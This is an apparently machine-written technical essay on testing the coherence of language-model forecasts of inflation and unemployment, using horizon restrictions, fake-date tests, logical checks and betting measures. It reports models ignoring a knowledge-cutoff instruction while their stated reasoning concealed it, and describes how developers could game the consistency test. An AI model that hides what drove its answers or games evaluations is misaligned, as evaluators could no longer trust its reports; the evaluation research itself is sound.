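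The two accounts differ on what happens if something unrelated to unemployment pushes inflation up by 1 point. Under $B_1$, unemployment rises by 0.5 points immediately and is 0.45 points higher in the next quarter (0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5). Under $B_2$, unemployment doesn't change at first and is 0.1 points higher in the next quarter.

Only a question that specifies the intervention can separate them, so the test uses vignettes. The tester can also check the model's answers to a vignette against the estimated law of motion. If the model answers that unemployment rises by $b$ at once, its answer for the next quarter should be $0.1 + 0.7b$. This holds only if inflation and unemployment are the only variables that affect what happens next. A fuel shortage that lasts for years would also matter, so the tester would have to add it to the state. The check also does not work for an intervention that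 changes the law itself, such as a new inflation target.

Potash's battery question shows how large the difference can be. In a table of 500 batteries, 59.8% of those charged slowly kept most of their capacity. But technicians had used slow charging mainly on batteries from a newer and better production line. If they had charged every battery slowly, the share would have been 52.6%. The table is enough to calculate the 52.6% only because the prompt states that only the production line affected both the charging method and the outcome, an assurance that economic data don't come with.

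### Coherent forecasters that fail

If $M_2 = M_1^2$ fails, at least one of several assumptions is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. The forecaster may have no single law, or its law may be non-linear or use more than the last quarter's figures. Economists call this the *joint-hypothesis problem*.

Suppose a forecaster expects next quarter's inflation to be 0.5 times this quarter's plus 0.3 times last quarter's, all measured from the average. If the histories follow the same rule and the tester regresses the forecasts on this quarter's inflation alone, the slope is about 0.71 for one quarter ahead and 0.66 for two. The forecaster is coherent but fails a test that requires the second slope to equal the square of the first, because the square of 0.71 is about 0.51.

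Including last quarter's values fixes this. The one-quarter coefficients are then 0.5 and 0.3, so the two-quarter coefficients should be 0.5² + 0.3 = 0.55 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which match the forecaster's answers. With two variables, let $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ be the matrices for this quarter and last quarter. The two-quarter forecasts must have the matrices $\Phi_1^2+\Phi_2$ and $\Phi_1\Phi_2$, which gives eight restrictions on the slopes and two on the intercepts. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) explains that if the current state is sufficient, direct multi-step predictions and repeated one-step predictions differ only through estimation error.

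A tester can check whether older figures matter by writing pairs of histories with the same last quarter and different earlier ones. Chen and Glasserman ran this kind of test in *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?* (2026), using transformers trained on a simulated *limit order book*, the list of unfilled orders to buy and sell at each price. The next event in their simulation depended only on the current list. The transformers almost always produced valid sequences of orders, but their forecasts for the same list changed with the events that had led to it. A simple table of how often each event followed each list passed a related test in 99.9% of cases, compared with 42 to 61% for the transformers, so the training data don't explain the transformers' failures.

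In that market, depending on older events was a mistake because the current list was sufficient. An economic forecaster may have good reason to use older figures, since it has to infer the law of motion from them. If its forecasts depend on older figures, that is a reason to add lags and test again before drawing any conclusion about coherence.

Uncertainty about the law can also make the two-quarter slope differ from the square of the one-quarter slope. Suppose a forecaster thinks inflation's persistence is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1. The forecaster's one-quarter slope is the average, 0.8, and its square is 0.64. The two-quarter slope is the average of 0.36 and 1, or 0.68. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the forecaster's belief about persistence. With one variable, this kind of uncertainty can only make the two-quarter slope larger than the square, so it can't explain a two-quarter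 slope that is smaller.

A coherent forecaster who uses older figures, expects high inflation to behave differently or is unsure about persistence will still pass the iterated expectations test if the tester measures its beliefs about the next quarter well. This makes the two tests more useful together. If the forecaster fails only the horizon restriction, it probably has a more complicated law than the regression allows. If it fails both tests by a wide margin, a real contradiction is more likely.

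### Real data and fake dates

Forecasts from simulated histories have no practical use because the country is made up. Using real data instead introduces *lookahead bias*, because a language model trained on text from 2025 already has information about what happened after 2008.

This bias could produce a false pass, even though the test never compares forecasts with outcomes. Suppose the real economy follows a linear law $A$, and a model recites the outcomes it remembers. Regressing those outcomes on the starting values would give roughly $A$ for one quarter ahead and $A^2$ for two. The model would appear to forecast from a single, correct law of motion when it was only recalling outcomes.

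Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checked whether models follow this instruction. One prompt gives the US interest rate, growth and inflation as of May 2005, tells the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002 except these figures, and asks for a forecast one year ahead. A second prompt is the same except that it gives the date as February 2030 and moves the other dates to match. A model that followed the instruction should give the same range of forecasts for both, because the usable information is the same.

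Eliseev and Seleznev ran this test on Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, three open models from 2025, for 80 quarters between 2005 and 2025. They collected 100 forecasts for each date and variable. All three models failed for interest rates, inflation and growth, even after a strict correction for testing many dates. The differences were especially noticeable around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the pandemic.

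For November 2008, the figures were 3.7% inflation, 0.8% growth and an interest rate of 1%. With the real date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession and gave lower forecasts for all three variables. With the fake date, they treated rising inflation as the greater danger. DeepSeek's explanations often seemed to rely only on the figures in the prompt, so reading them would not have revealed that the date affected the forecasts.

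A second version of the test moves the knowledge cutoff to the forecast date. It can also detect *context bias*, which arises because a model knows far more about conditions in 2005 than the prompt tells it, but will know much less about conditions after its training. Context bias is a problem for the joint test even if the model knows nothing about the future, because the tester no longer controls the information state. All three models failed this version too. In one answer about August 2008, Qwen mentioned the collapse in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

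A model might also fail because it misunderstands which date is the cutoff or responds to the date itself. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by varying the fake date up to 2035, and the forecasts mostly changed much less than they did between real and fake dates. Qwen's growth forecasts varied with the month, but a large difference between real and fake dates remained when the months matched. Passing wouldn't prove that a model had ignored the future, since it could use the same knowledge from after the cutoff under both dates.

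For the joint test, a tester could run each real history under both dates and estimate $M_1$ and $M_2$ separately for each date. If the matrices differ between the two dates, the real-date results partly reflect memory or background knowledge.

Other researchers measure the bias or avoid it:

- *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) estimates how strongly a model recalls each outcome and checks whether its forecasts are more accurate where recall is stronger. For Llama 3.3 70B, recall fell sharply in the year after its training data ended, and the link with accuracy disappeared.
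- *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a separate model for each year on text written up to then. This removes the problem at its source, but a tester interested in today's leading models can't substitute a much smaller one trained on about 100 billion words and word fragments.
- Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, collected estimates of 16 US indicators every hour before their official release. When they let a model continue for five days after a release, its estimates moved straight to the published figure.

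Live forecasts are the safest of these for measuring accuracy, but monthly figures accumulate slowly. Although a coherence test doesn't have to wait for outcomes, it needs many starting points, and the real economy provides only one at a time. The practical choice is to describe hypothetical starting points in an unnamed country or at a date well after the model's training, and to use real history only as a further check.

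### Wording and separate sessions

Andrews and Sarkar found that stray remarks can change a model's answers, so the prompts should differ only in the history, the variable and the horizon. They should also keep the model in one role. Andrews advises this because it isn't clear that answers given as, say, a cautious central banker and an optimistic investor ought to agree.

A fixed wording could still favour one horizon by accident, so the tester should repeat the test with several wordings, including different descriptions of the same event. Filbry and colleagues call this requirement *extensionality*, meaning that a probability should depend on the event, not on the phrase that names it. If the history ends at quarter 40, for example, "two quarters from now" and "quarter 42" should get the same forecast.

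With three wordings, the tester can also use Potash's correction for noise. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance between wordings, $\sigma^2/3$ of the squared average gap is noise:

$$\text{persistent gap} = \sqrt{\text{mean of (average gap)}^2 - \sigma^2/3}$$

Suppose gaps in unemployment forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.3 points between wordings, and the squares of the average gaps over three wordings have a mean of 0.05. Noise accounts for 0.09/3 = 0.03 of that mean. The remaining 0.02 corresponds to a typical persistent gap of √0.02, or about 0.14 points.

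The main test puts each question in a separate session, which, as Yuan and colleagues point out, is also how language model forecasters usually work. The test is worth repeating with all the questions in one session. If $M_2 = M_1^2$ holds only in the shared session, the model can calculate consistent forecasts but doesn't use the same law of motion across separate sessions.

### Reporting the size of a contradiction

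With enough answers, almost any forecaster will fail the test. If the standard errors shrink to 0.002, a gap of 0.01 between $M_2$ and $M_1^2$ is five standard errors from zero. But when inflation is 2 points above average, that gap changes the forecast by only 0.02 points, much less than the rounding in published unemployment rates. The missing link of 0.15 in the earlier example changes the forecast by 0.3 points, which could matter to someone setting interest rates.

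The tester should therefore convert the gaps into percentage points for typical starting values:

$$\text{gap in forecasts} = (c_2 - (I+M_1)c_1) + (M_2 - M_1^2)\,x$$

Testers should choose an acceptable gap, such as 0.1 points, before collecting any answers. If the whole confidence interval lies within 0.1 points of zero, the forecasts are consistent enough for most purposes, even if the Wald test rejects exact equality. If the interval runs from −0.5 to 0.5, the test has found no contradiction but hasn't ruled out a large one. Eliseev and Seleznev suggest a similar allowance for their test, which in its strict form requires two distributions to match exactly.

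The results should include $M_1$ as well as the gaps. A model that always predicts no change has $M_1 = M_2 = I$ and passes perfectly, but its law of motion contains no link between inflation and unemployment.

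## What the joint test and the logical checks each detect

Suppose inflation is 2 points above its mean and the quarterly change in unemployment is at its mean, which we can take to be zero. Four invented forecasters give these average forecasts, measured as distances from the mean in percentage points:

| Forecaster | Inflation, next quarter | Unemployment change, next quarter | Inflation, quarter after next | Unemployment change, quarter after next |
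|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.28 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.28 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 1.28 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.28 | 0.30 |

Forecaster 1 uses the law $M_1$ from the joint test, with the change in unemployment in place of its level. Forecaster 2 agrees with Forecaster 1 about next quarter but expects unemployment to fall after that. Forecaster 3 reverses the link, so that high inflation lowers unemployment. Forecaster 4 has the same averages as Forecaster 1 but, in separate sessions, gives a probability of 0.6 that unemployment will rise next quarter and 0.5 that it won't. The other three give probabilities that sum to 1.

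If the economy really follows Forecaster 1's law, and the tester asks about one quantity at a time, the results are:

| Forecaster | Logical checks | Betting measure | Horizon restriction | Comparison with data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | Pass | Pass | Fail, by 0.40 points | Fail two quarters ahead |
| 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 4 | Fail | Fail, profit of 0.05 | Pass | Averages pass, one probability fails |

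Only the comparison with data detects the errors of all three flawed forecasters, but it can require many quarters of data. If the change in unemployment follows a bell curve centered on 0.2 points, a 0.6 probability of a rise implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Forecaster 3's next-quarter forecast is 0.4 points too low, so its average error would reach two standard errors after about 16 quarters that start from this situation. Forecaster 4 gives a probability of 0.5 that should be 0.4, and detecting that error would take about 100 such quarters. The negation check needs only two answers, although Forecaster 4 barely fails it at the cutoff that Paleka and colleagues use.

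We also can't tell from outcomes what kind of mistake a forecaster has made. Forecaster 2 seems to have no single law, while Forecaster 3 has one that is false, much like the households in Hou and Wang's estimates, who exaggerate the effect of inflation on unemployment.

### Why no bet can exploit Forecaster 2

Forecaster 2's four averages fit a joint distribution, even if they look odd. In one such distribution, a separate fair coin toss puts each quantity 1 point above its forecast on heads or 1 point below on tails, so each quantity's average equals its forecast. A bettor who trades at those forecasts can't be sure of winning, because reversing every coin turns any gain into an equal loss.

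The argument extends to any number of quantities that are *logically independent*, meaning that every combination of their possible values could occur. For $n$ yes-or-no events, all $2^n$ combinations must be possible, which is how Gilio and Sanfilippo (2020) define the term in *Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms*. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be the quantities and $m_1, \dots, m_n$ the forecasts.

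1. If each $m_i$ lies between the lowest and highest possible values of $X_i$, some distribution $P_i$ has $m_i$ as its average.
2. Multiply these distributions together, as if the quantities were statistically independent: $P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = P_1(x_1) \times \dots \times P_n(x_n)$. Every combination is possible, so this is a legitimate joint distribution.
3. A bettor with stakes $s_i$ gains $\sum_i s_i(X_i - m_i)$. Under $P$, the average gain is $\sum_i s_i(m_i - m_i) = 0$. A gain that averages zero can't be positive in every outcome.

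Forecaster 2 doesn't have to believe that inflation and unemployment are unrelated. Its answers only have to leave that possibility open.

Asking more questions about each quantity alone doesn't help, because the tester can multiply the distributions that fit those answers too. For the same reason, when Andrews and Sarkar pooled the questions about two stocks, without any that linked the stocks, the guaranteed profit equalled the larger of the two stocks' separate profits. This would be true of any forecaster. The nearest coherent forecasts for each stock can always be combined, so the distance to coherence for both is the larger of the two distances.

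Asking about both quantities together imposes a limit, but often a loose one. Suppose Forecaster 2 gives a probability of 0.7 that inflation will stay above its mean next quarter and 0.6 that unemployment will rise. The bounds in *Conditional Random Quantities and Compounds of Conditionals* (2013) then allow it to give any probability from 0.3 to 0.6 that both will happen. The turnaround in its unemployment forecasts doesn't move its answer outside that range.

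### What other starting points add

To reject Forecaster 2, the tester needs either different questions or an assumption beyond the rules of probability. The horizon restriction adds the assumption that one law of motion applies in every quarter and from every starting point.

Even with this assumption, one starting point isn't enough. Forecaster 2's answers all follow from the law

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0\\0.1&-1.3\end{pmatrix}$$

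since 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × 1.6 − 1.3 × 0.2 = −0.10. This is a strange economy, in which each rise in unemployment leads to a larger fall and then to an even larger rise. A tester could rule out such explosive laws, but a second starting point is more informative. Suppose inflation is at its mean and the change in unemployment is 1 point above its mean, and Forecaster 2 predicts a change of 0.7 for the next quarter. The −1.3 must then be 0.7, and in the original situation the forecast for the quarter after next must be 0.1 × 1.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.30. Forecaster 2 gave −0.10.

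The two situations concern different made-up countries, so no bet connects them. A forecaster can coherently believe that rises in unemployment persist in one country and reverse in the other. The joint test detects Forecaster 2 because it assumes that both sets of answers come from the same law. That assumption is reasonable when the histories come from one law and the prompts differ only in their numbers, but a coherent forecaster could still reject it.

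### Asking conditional questions

Conditional questions can expose Forecaster 2 to a bettor within a single situation. Suppose it thinks that next quarter's inflation is equally likely to be 2.6 or 0.6 points above the mean, and that the change in unemployment will be 0.2 in both cases. The tester asks what it would forecast for the following quarter in each case. If it applies its usual one-quarter law, it answers

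$$0.1 \times 2.6 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.40 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.20$$

A bettor can agree to receive the actual change in unemployment and pay the direct forecast of −0.10, which means receiving 0.10. The bettor also agrees to pay the actual change and receive 0.40 if inflation is high or 0.20 if it is low. The actual change cancels out, so the bettor gains 0.50 if inflation is high or 0.30 if it is low.

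In this example, the tester can tell that Forecaster 2's answers are inconsistent without asking how likely it thinks each case is, because −0.10 lies outside the range from 0.20 to 0.40. If the conditional forecasts were 0.40 and −0.50, probabilities of 4/9 and 5/9 would make the answers consistent, so the tester would have to ask for the probabilities too. Bohren and Hauser (2024) prove more generally, in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, that some subjective model, possibly a false one, fits a person's reactions to news as long as their initial belief lies inside the range of their later beliefs. Usually many models fit, but at most one does if we also know how likely the person thinks each later belief is.

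Asking conditional questions in both directions can reveal a contradiction that neither direction reveals alone. Suppose a forecaster gives high inflation and rising unemployment a probability of 0.5 each. It gives rising unemployment a probability of 0.8 if inflation is high and 0.2 if it isn't, which correctly averages to 0.5. It gives high inflation a probability of 0.5 whether or not unemployment rises, which also averages to 0.5. But the first set of answers makes the probability of both events 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, while the second makes it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Someone who thinks that inflation causes unemployment and not the reverse could easily make this mistake by forgetting that an effect is also evidence about its cause.

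*Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of check to transformers that receive a table with some complete rows and predict a missing entry in another row. In one case, a model predicted a wine's quality rating without knowing its colour. It then predicted the rating for a red wine and for a white one, and the researchers averaged these two predictions, weighting them by the model's own probabilities for the colour. The average was very different from the direct prediction. Every model tested failed both checks on every dataset.

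Some of these failures may not be contradictions. For the direct prediction, the researchers had to remove the colour column from the whole table, so the model had less to learn from. Even a coherent forecaster might change its prediction after seeing how colour and quality are related in the other rows. Klötergens and colleagues prove that a gap between the predictions still means at least one of them is wrong. Someone testing a language model can avoid the ambiguity by keeping the history in the prompt the same and changing only the condition.

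### A longer memory or a hidden variable

Forecaster 2 has a good defence. Perhaps it thinks that inflation makes workers cheaper in real terms, and that firms take an extra quarter to respond by hiring. Its law for the change in unemployment $u$ could then be

$$u_{t+1} = 0.1\,\pi_t + 0.7\,u_t - 0.2\,\pi_{t-1}$$

where $\pi$ is inflation. If inflation was at its mean a quarter ago and has just jumped by 2 points, this law gives 0.2 for the next quarter and 0.1 × 1.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.10 for the one after. These are exactly Forecaster 2's answers, and they come from one fixed law. A variable missing from the prompt could have the same effect, such as a hiring subsidy that the government introduces a quarter after inflation rises.

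The tester can calculate how many variables such a law would need. Keep all earlier quarters at their means, vary only the latest quarter, and suppose that Forecaster 2's forecasts for the quarter after next follow

$$M_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&0\\-0.05&0.49\end{pmatrix}$$

Let the forecaster's full law be a matrix $F$ for $n$ variables, some of them hidden. $Q$ turns the latest inflation and unemployment figures into values for all $n$ variables, and $P$ picks out inflation and unemployment again. Then $M_h = PF^hQ$, and

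$$\begin{pmatrix}I&M_1\\M_1&M_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}P\\PF\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}Q&FQ\end{pmatrix}$$

The *rank* of a matrix is the number of its rows that can't be built from the others. The matrix on the left has rank at most $n$, because it is a product of matrices that pass through only $n$ variables. Its rank equals 2 plus the rank of $M_2 - M_1^2$, so it is 2 for Forecaster 1 and 3 for Forecaster 2. Forecaster 2 therefore needs at least one extra variable, which in the law above is the previous quarter's inflation.

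Researchers who study systems with hidden states use the same idea. They imagine a table with a row for every possible history, a column for every possible future event and a prediction in each cell. According to *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (2014), the rank of this table is a lower bound on the number of hidden states that a standard model needs. In the economic test, adding forecasts for three and four quarters ahead enlarges the matrix. If its rank stays at 3, one extra variable explains all the answers. If the rank rises with each added horizon, the defence requires more and more hidden variables.

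*Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) points out that errors in the estimates generally raise the rank, so even Forecaster 1 would appear to need extra variables if its answers varied a little. The tester has to judge whether the extra rank is larger than noise would produce, and for two horizons can use the Wald statistic to do so.

A more direct way to check the defence is to compare histories that differ only in their earlier quarters, as in the joint test. If inflation has been 2 points above its mean for two quarters, the law with the longer memory gives a next-quarter forecast of 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. If Forecaster 2 still forecasts 0.2, it doesn't use that law.

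Suppose its next-quarter forecasts never depend on anything before the latest quarter, whatever history the tester writes. They are then always $M_1$ times the latest figures. Iterated expectations therefore require

$$E_t[x_{t+2}] = E_t[M_1 x_{t+1}] = M_1 E_t[x_{t+1}] = M_1^2 x_t$$

Here $x$ is inflation and the change in unemployment together, and $E_t$ is the average given the history up to quarter $t$. Adding a hidden variable cannot make this kind of forecaster coherent. If the variable mattered and the forecaster inferred it from the history, the next-quarter forecasts would depend somewhat on the earlier quarters.

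### Why some escape always remains

The last argument assumes that $M_1$ will still apply next quarter. Forecaster 2 could expect a change on a particular date, such as when a hiring subsidy starts in quarter 42 and the history ends in quarter 40. The tester can add a quarter 41 with figures of 1.6 and 0.2 and ask about quarter 42. An answer of −0.10 would support this defence, and 0.30 would count against it. But the forecaster might expect changes on other dates, and the tester cannot check every date.

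The question itself may also carry information. Forecaster 2 might treat a question about the quarter after next as evidence that the person asking expects a turning point. Its two forecasts would then be based on different information and wouldn't have to agree. *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* (Shmaya and Yariv, 2016) shows that any behaviour is consistent with standard updating if researchers place no limits on such assumptions about an experiment.

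They also find that standard updating becomes testable again when the experiment restricts those assumptions, for example by generating the information during the experiment. A tester of language models could explain in the prompt that a random draw chose the variable and the horizon. In a longer session, the tester could collect the first forecast, draw the next quarter's figures by a procedure already described to the model, and then request a second forecast. The model could still treat the explanation as false, though there would be little reason for it to do so.

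However carefully the prompts are written, they produce a finite set of answers, and a sufficiently complicated law can fit almost any finite set. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) proves a related limit for data on people's choices over time. Choices can fail to fit its model of learning, but when they do fit, researchers can't tell whether people updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule or by some other method, or whether the hidden state they were learning about was fixed or changing.

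Each assumption we add to fit Forecaster 2's answers to one model makes that model harder to use. We can predict the forecaster's answers to new questions if we add one lag, but not if we add a separate hidden variable for each horizon and a special belief about why people ask. The tester should therefore decide in advance how many lags and hidden variables to allow, and report that Forecaster 2 has no law of motion within that limit.

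### Choosing a method

The methods differ in cost and in the subjects they can cover. The figures for the horizon restriction come from the proposed test, and those for the logical checks and the betting measure come from studies by Paleka and colleagues and by Andrews and Sarkar.

| Method | Main assumption | Needs outcomes? | Amount of data | Subjects | Easy way to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
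| Logical checks | The questions are related as the tester believes | No | Up to 15,000 answers per forecaster | Almost any yes-or-no event | Answer 50% to everything, which passes seven of the ten |
| Betting measure | The tester knows which combinations of events are possible | No | 1,400 answers per run | Sets of overlapping events | Adjust the answers afterwards |
| Horizon restriction | One law with a limited number of lags | No | 12,000 answers | Quantities measured repeatedly | Always predict no change |
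| Iterated expectations | The tester can measure what the forecaster expects next quarter | No | Several extra answers per history | Anything forecast more than once | Never revise a forecast |
| Comparison with data | The forecaster hasn't seen the outcomes | Yes | One outcome per quarter for each variable | Anything with a known outcome | Recall outcomes from training |

The logical checks are the natural choice for probabilities of elections, wars or court rulings, because a particular election, for example, happens once and has no law of motion to estimate. The checks and the betting measure also suit distant events. Andrews and Sarkar asked about stock returns on single days two, five and ten years ahead, and found average guaranteed profits of 0.007 to 0.008.

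The betting measure is better when someone will use many overlapping probabilities together, for example to price insurance or compare candidates in a race, because it checks all of them at once. But someone has to work out how the events are related. Yuan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method for repairing forecasts, which handles three kinds of logical relation and must be given them in advance. They leave "soft" relations to future work. The link between inflation and unemployment is soft because a forecaster can deny it without contradicting itself.

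A central bank that wants a language model to forecast inflation and unemployment over several quarters should use the horizon restriction. Forecaster 2 would pass every check on separate probabilities and still give the bank a path for unemployment that conflicts with the forecaster's own model of how the economy moves. The bank should also run the logical checks, because Forecaster 4 passes the horizon restriction but fails them.

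Cheating matters most when developers train on the test. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to score well on consistency without forecasting any better, and suggest having an adversary write checks that it expects the model to fail. The horizon restriction has a similar weakness. A developer could have software fit a vector autoregression to each history and return the resulting forecasts, which would pass almost perfectly. Those forecasts would come from one law, but the language model's answers to a question about an oil shock might not follow it. Mixing vignettes and conditional questions into the test makes this shortcut less useful.

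Hou and Wang's joint-learning test is more practical for human forecasters because it works with an existing survey. It could help distinguish Forecaster 1 from Forecaster 3, but it wouldn't show that Forecaster 2's forecasts at different horizons conflict.

Choosing the more accurate of Forecasters 1 and 3, which are both coherent, requires outcomes, preferably ones from after the model's training.
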